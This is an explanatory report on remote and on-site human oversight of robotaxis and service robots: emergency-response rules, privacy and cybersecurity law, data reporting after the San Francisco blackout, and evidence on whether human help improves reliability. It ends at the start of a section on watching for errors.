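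Stricter duties on emergencies took effect on July 1, 2026:

- The company must staff an emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and answer within 30 seconds.
- Emergency workers standing beside a car must be able to reach remote staff through a voice link, also within 30 seconds.
- Remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
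- When officials tell the company to keep its cars out of an area, it must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo 31 times on the day of the blackout and waited more than an hour in total. If Waymo had answered each call within 30 seconds, the dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes. But the rule requires a dedicated phone line without requiring separate staff to answer it. If the same people also handle the cars' requests for help, a surge in requests could delay responses to both the dispatchers and the cars.

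The deadlines also cover communication rather than results. A company meets the 30-second deadline once somebody answers the call, even if the car then blocks the fire engine for half an hour. It meets the two-minute deadline by sending its cars the order to leave an area, even if they are stuck in traffic and cannot leave. The wording also joins the three abilities of remote staff with "or", so a company might argue that being able to immobilize a car is enough. That would not help a crew whose way is already blocked.

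Since July 1, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Assembly's briefing points out two weaknesses: the notices carry no set penalty, and police need not send the DMV a copy, so the DMV must rely on the company to report its own violations.

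The DMV's new power to restrict a service may matter more. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. Now it can also reduce a company's fleet, service area or hours, or require a person in the car under certain conditions. Companies must also show that they can pay court judgments for injuries and damage, through insurance or other means.

### The state commission, Congress and the pavement

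The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service rather than the driving. On August 28, 2025, it opened rulemaking R.25-08-013 to continue its earlier work on robotaxis (CPUC, 2025). A commissioner proposed the first decision on September 4, 2026. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission approves it, and the earliest possible vote is October 8.

CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) mainly covers administrative matters: exemptions, airport service, public maps of where the cars may operate, and how a suspended company regains its permit. It sets no staffing levels for remote assistance. California's airports wanted companies resuming a suspended pilot service to start with safety drivers in their cars. The proposal would instead let commission staff restore a permit once the DMV has restored its own and the company has shown that it fixed the problem.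 The rulemaking will stay open, and the commission has yet to decide on children who travel alone.

No federal law covers the safety of driverless vehicles, so none sets standards for their remote staff. According to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bipartisan House bill, would be the first such law, but it was still a draft in early May. Versions from 2017 and 2021 failed. After the San Francisco blackout, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised the federal road-safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, Cyprus Mail reported. She wants companies to have backup staff for catastrophic failures.

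States also regulate pavement delivery robots. In Texas, the robots may travel at up to 10 mph where people walk but must yield to them, and the company must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. The company must also have someone who can monitor or control the robots, but the law doesn't require that person to be watching them, so one employee could be responsible for hundreds of unwatched robots. Serve Robotics chooses to have one supervisor for every four moving robots, and under a law like this it could assign more robots to each supervisor as its software improves.

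### China's permit pause and its draft standard

After the Wuhan halt, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities, Gioino wrote, citing Bloomberg. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that the shares of Chinese robotaxi companies fell. By July 23, China had begun issuing licences again, The Straits Times reported.

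A planned national standard could have a more lasting effect. It would be mandatory, unlike ISO's standards for service robots. Its drafters completed the version for final approval on June 16, 2026, according to ifeng, but it still needed official approval and publication before it could bind anyone. Under the draft, if the connection becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must respond reasonably and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

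The standard's effect depends on what counts as "reasonable". The Wuhan cars did respond by themselves, by stopping. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026), drawing on Chinese media, reports that a safe stop may be right for one car but endangers traffic across the city when dozens stop together. A standard that accepted any controlled stop would change little. To prevent a repeat of the Wuhan failure, it would have to require cars to reach the roadside or another suitable place without help, and regulators would have to test this by disconnecting many cars at once.

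### A capable person or a machine that does not need one

Germany, Japan and California mainly try to ensure that a capable person is available, while China's draft standard is meant to ensure that the car can manage when nobody is, so the two approaches address different failures.

| Failure | Does a capable remote person help? | Does the ability to cope alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| A firefighter needs a stopped car moved | Yes, if somebody answers and the connection works | Only if the car understands the firefighter |
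| The robot misidentifies what it has hit | Yes, if the robot waits for the person's decision | No, because the robot does not know that it is wrong |
| The whole fleet loses its connection | No | Yes |
| Hundreds of robots ask for help at once | Only with enough staff | Yes, because fewer of them need to ask |
| A wheel breaks or the battery is empty | No, somebody has to go there | No |

In a 2023 collision, a Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over by itself, which shows the risk of relying on the machine alone. A rule that only required cars to clear the road without help could encourage more such mistakes. A person looking through the side camera might have seen the woman's legs, but only if the car had stayed still until they answered.

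In Wuhan, China's limit of three cars per remote operator would have required Baidu to have at least 334 operators on duty for its 1,000 cars, but none of them could have moved a car if the connection was down. More operators would help in a blackout like San Francisco's, where the connection largely held, but even there it was cheaper to make the cars send fewer requests for help.

The two requirements can also conflict, because a robot that must stop as soon as it loses its connection to its supervisor cannot move out of a road or doorway by itself. Lawmakers could reconcile them by allowing a disconnected robot only a short, slow drive to a safe place, and no movement after any unexplained physical contact.

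Legal requirements should also depend on fleet size. Cummings and Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, both want companies to obtain extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. This is a better test of a large fleet than each assistant's training record, because an earthquake could cut the connection, block roads and multiply requests for help at the same time.

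Indoors, an on-site employee can do much of what remote staff cannot. For example, a porter who knows how to release a robot's wheels can clear a doorway without a network connection. Few laws require hospitals to have such an employee. On public roads, people who don't work for the company often have to move stuck vehicles. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that police officers and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Under California's new rules, they can speak to someone within 30 seconds, but they may still have to move the car themselves.

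## Which data and security rules apply to robots that watch and record?

A robot that moves among people needs cameras or other sensors to avoid them, so it may record patients, hotel guests and passers-by without their consent. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever runs the robot to justify and limit these recordings, and newer laws make manufacturers secure their robots and report attacks. The United States relies mostly on state laws, and China has detailed rules on filming in public and on data from cars. Remote oversight makes privacy harder to protect, because a person who helps a robot from a distance usually has to watch its camera feed.

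### What a robot collects, and where one picture goes

| Data | What the service uses it for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Avoiding people, finding objects, remote assistance | Faces, visitors, a patient's condition |
| Sound | Voice commands, calls to customer support | Private conversations |
| Maps | Localization and route planning | The layout of a home or ward |
| Locations and times | Planning and tracking deliveries | When somebody is at home |
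| Customer details | Orders, hand-over and billing | Names, addresses, room numbers |
| Fault logs | Repairs | Little about people, unless they include pictures |

Suppose a bed blocks the hospital robot's corridor, and the robot's camera photographs the patient lying in it. The robot's own computer checks the picture for obstacles. If the robot deleted the picture after this check, the picture would never leave the robot. But the robot cannot find a way past the bed, so it sends the picture through the supplier's cloud server to a remote assistant's screen.

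The server may keep a copy with the fault log. Weeks later, an engineer may pick that copy as a good example of a blocked corridor, and a contractor's employee may draw a box around the bed and label it. The picture then becomes part of a training set, the examples the next version of the software learns from. By then three companies may hold copies, possibly in different countries, and deleting one does not delete the others.

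The robot needs to share only a small part of what it records. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 432,000 in a 12-hour day. If the robot calls for help five times a day, for two minutes each time, the assistants need 6,000 of those pictures, or 1.4%. The supplier may want to upload the rest for training, but that is a different purpose and needs its own justification.

### The GDPR in a hospital or hotel

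The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. This includes a clear picture of a patient, even if the robot has no record of their name.

The hospital decides why the robot records and what happens to the pictures, so it is the "controller" and has most of the legal duties. A supplier that stores the pictures only on the hospital's instructions is a "processor", and the two need a written contract. If the supplier also trains its own software on the pictures, it becomes a controller for that use. A hospital should check whether the contract allows this before it signs.

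The GDPR accepts six reasons for using personal data, called lawful bases, and a controller needs at least one. Asking everyone in a corridor for consent is impractical. A hotel can usually rely on its legitimate interest in running a robot that does not bump into people, as long as the guests' interests do not outweigh it. A public hospital would more likely rely on its public task.

Using health information requires a further justification, such as providing care, and a picture of someone in a hospital bed may well reveal health information. Delivering a patient's antibiotic is part of her care, but using the pictures to improve a supplier's next product is not. Using a robot to recognize guests by their faces normally requires their explicit consent.

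People also have a right to know who is filming them and why. In a December 2025 case about body cameras on Stockholm ticket inspectors, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must get this information when the recording happens. It accepted a short notice with the main points if the rest is easy to find. A robot could carry a camera symbol, the hospital's name and a link to the details. Some patients will not be able to read the notice, so staff should also be able to explain the robot to them.

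Data minimisation means collecting no more data than the purpose requires. A hospital could choose a robot that navigates mainly by laser scanner, point the robot's camera at the floor, or have the robot delete pictures within seconds unless it needs help. These choices also limit the damage if somebody breaks into the supplier's server.

The controller must carry out an impact assessment before introducing robots that are likely to create a high risk to people's privacy. Large-scale use of health data and large-scale monitoring of public places require one. A hospital with 20 camera robots should expect to need an assessment, while a small restaurant with one laser-guided tray carrier probably won't need one.

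Data sent outside the EU needs additional protection, and European data regulators treat viewing it from abroad as a transfer. These rules therefore apply when a remote assistant in the Philippines sees the corridor for 30 seconds, even if nobody there saves the picture. The EU has not recognized the Philippines as having adequate data protection, so the hospital or supplier would normally need standard contract clauses and an assessment of local law. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely.

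Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Most decisions a delivery robot makes fall outside it.

| Decision | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| The robot brakes for a visitor | No, the effect is not serious enough |
| The robot takes another corridor | No |
| Software alone decides which patient gets medicine first | Possibly, if a delay could affect treatment |
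| A reception robot turns a guest away because of an automatic fraud score | Probably |

Where Article 22 applies, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent, a law that specifically allows the automated decision, or a contract that makes it necessary. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for a human to review the decision. Article 22 would still apply if an employee approved every score without looking at the case. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of high-risk systems, whether or not they make decisions about individuals.

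The GDPR exempts purely personal activities at home, so the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner does not have to put up a sign for visitors. The exemption does not cover a manufacturer that receives the robot's pictures.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, although hospitals must follow federal rules on patient information. California's Consumer Privacy Act requires larger businesses to tell people what personal data they collect, delete it on request in many cases, and let people refuse its sale. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not generally require a business to have a lawful basis before it starts recording. California also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, which a robot with a microphone could pick up in a hotel corridor.

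Illinois is stricter about faces, requiring a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's facial geometry. People can sue for $1,000 or more without proving financial loss. The law exempts information that a health-care provider captures from patients. Texas also requires consent to capture such data for commercial purposes, but only its attorney general can sue. A robot that only detects that someone is in its way probably falls outside both laws, but they may apply to one that recognizes regular customers' faces and greets them by name.

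In China, the Personal Information Protection Law permits cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and requires clear signs. It is unclear how this applies to a pavement robot that films to avoid hitting people. Rules in force since June 2025 prohibit businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would work equally well.

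China's 2021 rules for cars are more specific. They treat video from outside a car as "important data" if it shows faces or number plates. Companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. A Chinese robotaxi company therefore could not easily move its remote assistants to a cheaper country, as Waymo has done.

### Leaks and weak security

The best-known leak of robot pictures came from workers hired to label them, not from a break-in. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had photographed people at home in 2020, including a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label pictures for training AI, and workers in Venezuela shared some of the images in online groups. iRobot said that these robots were not on sale and that the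 testers had agreed to the recording. It stopped working with the service provider that had leaked the images.

Outsiders have abused home robots too. In 2024, attackers took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several US cities and shouted racist insults at the owners through the speakers.

Security researchers have since found weaknesses in several other kinds of robots:

- In August 2025, a researcher known as BobDaHacker reported that Pudu Robotics, a large Chinese maker of restaurant robots, did not properly check who was giving its robots orders. An outsider could have redirected them or cancelled deliveries. Pudu ignored the warnings, according to the researcher, until its restaurant customers heard about the problem, and then fixed it within two days.
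- In September 2025, other researchers described a flaw in the humanoids and robot dogs of Unitree, another Chinese maker, that could let one hijacked robot infect others nearby. The security company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid also sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without informing its owner. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.
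- In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller had gained access to about 7,000 others in 24 countries, including live video and floor plans. DJI said that it had already found the flaw itself, and it fixed it with two updates that month.

These three reports show that attacks were possible, but not that criminals carried them out. The Pudu and DJI flaws exposed thousands of robots through a single weakness, much as one cloud outage can stop a whole fleet. Because the flaws affected central systems, a restaurant could not have prevented this by choosing a better password.

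Regulators have begun to run their own tests on robots. In September 2025, South Korea's consumer agency published test results for six robot vacuum cleaners. It found that outsiders could access pictures or camera functions on models from three makers, which agreed to make improvements.

### What European law requires of manufacturers

Several EU laws on connected products now apply to robots, and their start dates are easy to confuse.

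| Start date | Law | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | Cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive | New internet-connected wireless products must protect networks and personal data |
| September 12, 2025 | Data Act | Users can obtain the data that their connected products generate |
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers must report attacks that exploit weaknesses, and severe security incidents |
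| September 12, 2026 | Data Act, design duty | New products must make this data easily accessible by design |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Products must be secure by design and receive security updates |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns criminals are exploiting a flaw in its robots, for example to watch through their cameras, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The 
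reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties also cover robots it sold before the law took effect.

A flaw triggers the duty only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so one found only by a well-meaning researcher does not count. Based on what the researchers reported, the Pudu and DJI flaws would probably not have qualified. But from December 2027, manufacturers will need a contact address for reports of flaws and a process for handling them, so ignoring a researcher's emails could break the law. They will also have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life.

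The Act excludes medical devices and approved motor vehicles, which have their own cybersecurity rules, but the GDPR still applies to them. If a leak of personal data is likely to put people at risk, the controller must tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it. One attack on a hospital's robots could therefore require both the manufacturer and the hospital to file reports, under different laws.

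The Data Act lets the hospital, as the user of the robots, request data such as fault codes, battery levels and running times, and pass them to an independent repair company. This applies whether it bought or rented the robots. The hospital could then count how often its robots stopped last month and how long each stop lasted, instead of relying on the supplier's failure rate. The supplier can protect its trade secrets, but it can refuse to share data for that reason only in exceptional cases. Small manufacturers are largely exempt.

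### When the helper has to see your home

Humanoid robots often need a person to control them, so someone who buys one for the home may be letting a stranger see inside. In October 2025, the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid. For chores NEO has not learned, an employee can control it through a virtual-reality headset while watching through its cameras. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Wall Street Journal that the company needs data from customers' homes to improve the product. 1X said owners would have to approve each session, and could put rooms off limits and have the software blur people.

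These controls help the owner more than anyone else in the home. A guest or a cleaner has not approved the session and may not know that someone is watching. Blurring can also hide what the helper needs to check. An employee can fold laundry next to a blurred figure, but in the Cruise collision the useful detail was the woman's legs in a side camera's picture. Software that failed to identify her as a person might not have blurred her, but software that blurs too much could hide such details. One compromise is to replace a person with a plain outline and show the full picture only after a collision or another emergency.

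The dispute over robotaxis is mostly about remote assistance staff who work abroad. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Waymo and Tesla on February 3, 2026, warning that remote assistance involves sending continuous video, sensor data and sound, possibly including views inside the car and conversations with passengers (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He asked both companies who can access this data, how long they keep it, and how they protect the connection. He also argued that hostile actors could more easily take over an assistance centre overseas, and that its staff might not be subject to American data-protection rules.

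Two weeks later, Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, asked the Transportation Secretary to investigate. He cited a Waymo executive's Senate testimony that the company has remote staff in the Philippines (Representative Buddy Carter's office, 2026). Carter wanted to know whether foreign staff can access recordings of conversations in the cars, which may pass military or other government sites. He also suggested in the letter that such workers might have no regard for passengers' safety, but gave no evidence.

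Waymo replied that its assistants advise the cars but do not drive them, and that its staff in the Philippines hold driving licences and pass background checks. Vetted assistants still see images from the cars, even if they do not drive them. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that Tesla lets its remote staff drive, but only after they have tried the other ways to help.

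Moving the helpers to the United States would bring them under American law and make it easier to prosecute someone who leaked a recording, but it would not stop an American employee from photographing a screen. Limiting what each helper sees, preventing downloads and logging every session would reduce that risk in any country. Keeping the passenger's conversation with customer support separate from the video that a helper uses to choose a lane would also reduce it.

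Waymo says its support staff contact riders when a trip is interrupted and can explain how to get out safely. Removing every microphone to protect privacy would make it harder to help someone in a stranded car.

California's new robotaxi law, Senate Bill 1246, will require remote drivers to be in the United States from July 2028. Engadget discusses the law alongside Waymo's overseas helpers, but the requirement may not apply to them if they only give advice. Markey points out in his letter that steering a car and giving it specific directions can be hard to tell apart in practice.

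### The records San Francisco wants

Robotaxi companies also hold detailed records of their service, which reveal less about passengers. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) requires them to report every stoppage of two minutes or more in passenger service. For each stoppage, they must report the exact place, the start and end times, whether a passenger was on board, whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a crossing, a bus or a fire crew, and how the stop ended. If someone had to go to the car, the company must also report when that person set out and arrived.

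The companies had wanted to report only stops that ended with someone retrieving the car, but the commission chose the broader definition. San Francisco had asked the commission to settle in advance which details would be public. The commission postponed that decision until companies had made complete confidentiality claims for the new data.

That decision became important after the blackout of December 20, 2025. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that at a commission hearing on January 9, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and would not say how many cars had stalled or when, and some people in the audience laughed. CPUC's *Email Ruling* (2026) confirmed January 30 as the deadline for written answers. On that day, Waymo disclosed its totals of 829 cars and 1,593 stops. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it was keeping its confidentiality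 claims over the same kind of data in its quarterly reports.

The city welcomed the figures but said they left out what it most needed, which was how long each stop lasted and where it happened. Without those details, SFMTA could not compare the stops with the locations of fire stations, tram lines or emergencies. It had to assume that as many as 64 stops had ended only when someone retrieved the car. With the details, the city could look for patterns, such as a robotaxi depot too close to an important emergency site, and use them in disaster exercises.

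When the reporting rules were being drafted, Waymo and the industry's trade association had argued that the public could misread data on routine stops. Some accounts of the blackout did mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. A table with an anonymous ID for each car would have prevented that, so the mistake is a better reason to publish more detail than to publish none.

The trade-secret argument is harder to judge from outside. Exact locations might show a competitor where Waymo's software performs poorly or where demand is high. Exact places and times could also reveal a passenger's trip, even though there is no driver's privacy to protect. The commission could still give the city full records under a confidentiality agreement and publish a version with only the neighbourhood and the hour. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* already tells companies to submit a public copy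 that replaces only the confidential cells with "REDACTED" and leaves the rest searchable.

Past records would help with planning, but an emergency dispatcher could not use them to find a car that is stuck now. During the blackout, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive for three hours with the locations of the company's stuck cars, as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports. After the July 4 traffic jam, Lurie asked the state to make companies share live operational data with city officials, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

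Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, partly meets that request. During a fleetwide failure, companies will have to tell the affected cities immediately the location and condition of their cars. They must also send the DMV quarterly records of stuck cars, obstructions and response times, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The DMV will publish summary statistics for each company.

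These records will also affect fines. A company can owe up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Unless the city keeps its own record of when it made the request, it will have to rely on the company's.

The new duties do not start until July 1, 2028, and a quarterly summary may still leave out where each stop happened and how long it lasted. The proposed decision that CPUC issued in September 2026 does not rule on the confidentiality claims. In the EU, a city could use the Data Act to demand data from a company during an officially declared emergency, but an ordinary power cut might not qualify.

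San Francisco has reason to doubt that the commission will act quickly. In August 2025 the commission voted to release safety reports from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, but it had not released them by June 2026 (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't*). In October 2026, a local transportation leader was again asking for data on collisions and assaults (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

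## Does human oversight make the service more reliable?

Human oversight makes a robot service more reliable when people get stopped robots moving again or answer questions the robots cannot settle alone. It helps much less when people have to watch robots that are nearly always right, and a person who checks every decision of a very reliable robot can make the service worse. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments and accident investigations, because robotaxi companies keep their figures on human help secret.

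### Three jobs for the people behind the robot

The same porter or remote assistant may do three different jobs, and good performance at one is only weak evidence of good performance at the others.

| Job | Example in a hospital | Who has to notice the problem? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent an error | A porter watching the camera stops the robot before it enters the wrong ward | The person | Attention fades when little happens |
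| Answer a request for help | The robot asks whether it may pass a bed in the corridor | The robot | The answer may be late or wrong |
| Restore service after a failure | A porter frees the wheels and pushes the robot out of a doorway | Anyone who finds the robot, or the robot itself | Somebody may have to be nearby |

To prevent an error, a person must notice something that the robot has missed, often within seconds. A stopped robot is much easier to notice, and the person usually has more time to deal with it.

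### Restoring service after a failure

The case for human help is strongest on reliability, because a robot that cannot recover by itself stays stuck until someone helps it. The hospital robot is also available much more of the time if a porter can restart it on the spot than if it has to wait hours for a technician.

Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, studied who should help a robot recover from failures. Twenty people took part in pairs, helping a nursing robot that collected medicines from shelves. One person in each pair sat at a screen with camera views and buttons for commands such as "Grasp". The other was in the room with the robot and wore a headset that displayed its requests. Each person also solved small Sudoku puzzles, which represented a nurse's other work, and had to stop whenever the robot assigned them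 a failure.

The researchers staged five kinds of failure: the robot could not detect the medicine, another object hid it, it had expired, the gripper missed it, or the medicine was too big to grip. Only the person in the room could deal with the last kind.

In some trials, the robot assigned failures at random. In others, a program gave each helper a score and chose the higher one:

score = ability × (expected benefit − share of the work done so far)

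Ability measures how well a helper's estimated physical skill, mental skill and responsiveness match the failure. Expected benefit rises with the urgency of the failure and the helper's past speed. Suppose a failure has the highest urgency and both helpers are fully able to solve it. The local helper has averaged 30 seconds per failure and the remote helper 65, against a limit of 100 seconds. If they have done equal work, the local helper scores 0.35 and the remote helper 0.175, so the local helper gets the job. Once the local helper has done 65% of the work, the scores are 0.20 and 0.325, so the remote helper gets the job.

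| Average result | Random assignment | Assignment by score |
|---|---|---|
| Total time the robot waited for people to solve failures | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Time to finish the task | 633 seconds | 572 seconds |
| Failures the pair solved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Failures the remote helper solved within the limit | 40.5% | 55% |
| Failures the local helper solved within the limit | 99.2% | 100% |
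| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

The program cut the waiting time by 18% without slowing the helpers' other work. The difference between helpers in the room and remote helpers was much larger than the difference between the two methods. Helpers in the room almost always solved the failure within the time limit, while remote helpers did so in only about half of cases. A late solution still got the robot going, because the limits were based only on how urgent the failure was.

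The experiment had no trials without helpers, so it does not measure how much human help adds. The participants were also young adults solving puzzles, and a nurse might respond more slowly during a medicine round. Even so, the results support training someone on the ward before hiring another person to help remotely, at least for robots that handle objects.

A remote person can do more for a car, because no one has to pick anything up. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

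Remote driving is riskier. Tesla lets remote staff drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. By September 2026, Tesla had submitted 36 robotaxi incident reports, five of them for collisions that happened after a remote employee took control. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which draws on the car-news site Electrek, describes these collisions. In Dallas, a car touched a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, one remote driver steered a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barrier at 9 mph.

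Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take over, so outsiders can't calculate a collision rate. Staff also take over only after a car has got into trouble, often in a tight space, so their record would look worse than the software's even if they drove equally well. A scraped bumper may be acceptable when it clears a blocked street, but a crash into a fence at 8 mph shows that remote recovery needs a speed limit below 10 mph.

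### Answering a robot's request for help

The CoBots are an early example of robots designed to ask for help. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, in *CoBots*, call this approach "symbiotic autonomy", in which the robot does what it can and seeks out people to help with the rest. A CoBot had no arms, so it needed somebody's help to use the lift.

Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, worked out whom a robot should ask for help with a lift. The robot first drives to the lift and waits for someone who is going to use it anyway, since helping is little trouble for that person. If nobody comes, it chooses an office based on the distance, the chance that the person is in and not busy, and how often and how recently it has asked them. That person then walks back with the robot, presses the button and holds the doors. In tests, this was faster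 than waiting at the lift indefinitely and interrupted fewer people than always going to the offices.

The factors came from a survey of 50 people. Most said they would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building, but they were less willing if the robot had asked them often or recently. After helping, 69% would do so again within eight hours if nobody else had been at the lift. This fell to 47% if they found that someone there could have helped instead. The respondents were answering about imagined situations, and real office workers might lose patience sooner. A service that relies on passers-by should therefore treat their help as limited, even though it is free.

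Helpers also make mistakes. Of the 222 corrections that people made to the CoBots' estimated positions, 26 followed an earlier correction in the same run. More than three-quarters of these repeat corrections came within half a kilometre. Biswas and Veloso believe they came so soon because even an operator often finds it hard to enter the robot's position correctly. If so, about one correction in ten was needed because the previous one had not worked.

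### What the robotaxi companies told the Senate

Robotaxis request help far more often than any research robot, so their records could answer much of this question. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often people help their vehicles and how often this help changes what a vehicle does. His office reported that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff help.

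Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. The company's 3,000 cars make more than 400,000 trips a week. Seventy people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so a trip can use at most about one minute and 46 seconds of an assistant's time on average. The true figure must be lower, because assistants also wait between requests and deal with collisions. The cars do most of the driving without help, but a few seconds of advice can still determine whether a trip ends safely.

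A count of requests alone could mislead. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before an assistant answers. That is a good reason to also publish the share of requests in which the answer changed the car's plan, but Waymo treats both figures as trade secrets. In its own letter to Markey, Motional only broke down its remote interactions by type. About 90% concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that its software has improved at getting around obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, it does not show that the cars need less help overall.

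Markey also asked about connection delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's typical delay was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 on average but 500 in the worst case. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

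Research cited in Markey's report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 9 mph travels 1.2 metres in that time, so a remote driver sees an obstacle as farther away than it is. The delay matters much less for an assistant who answers a question from a stationary car, because reading the question and checking the picture takes seconds. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Delay figures from Tesla would therefore be the most useful, because it allows remote driving.

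### A wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, shortly before 8 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

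The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred.

In this case, the car acted correctly at first, but the assistant's answer led it to do the wrong thing. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation, because the assistant worked in Michigan, where Waymo's connection is typically faster than from abroad, and both the car and the bus were standing still. The assistant may have misread the picture or not seen the flashing lights clearly. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

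All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to follow it. Zoox said that its robotaxis would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

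The car can reject advice when it can detect the danger itself, as it could with the cyclist. It is least able to do so on the question that made it ask for help. In Austin, the car asked because it was unsure whether the bus's signals were active, so it had no firm evidence for rejecting the answer.

A company could reduce this risk by having a second person check before the car moves whenever the assistant says that the signals are not active. If the assistant says that they are active, the car can keep waiting. Two people looking at the same blurred picture might make the same mistake, so the second should see a fresh view, perhaps from another camera.

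Better answers would not have prevented all of the school bus incidents. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 for a software update that it said it had already completed in November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry on November 9, 2026 into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had occurred after the update.

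In response to the earlier complaints, Waymo said that none of the events had led to a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Five human drivers also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning. Waymo could well be right, but a fair comparison requires knowing how many times its cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped school bus in Austin.

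### Watching for errors

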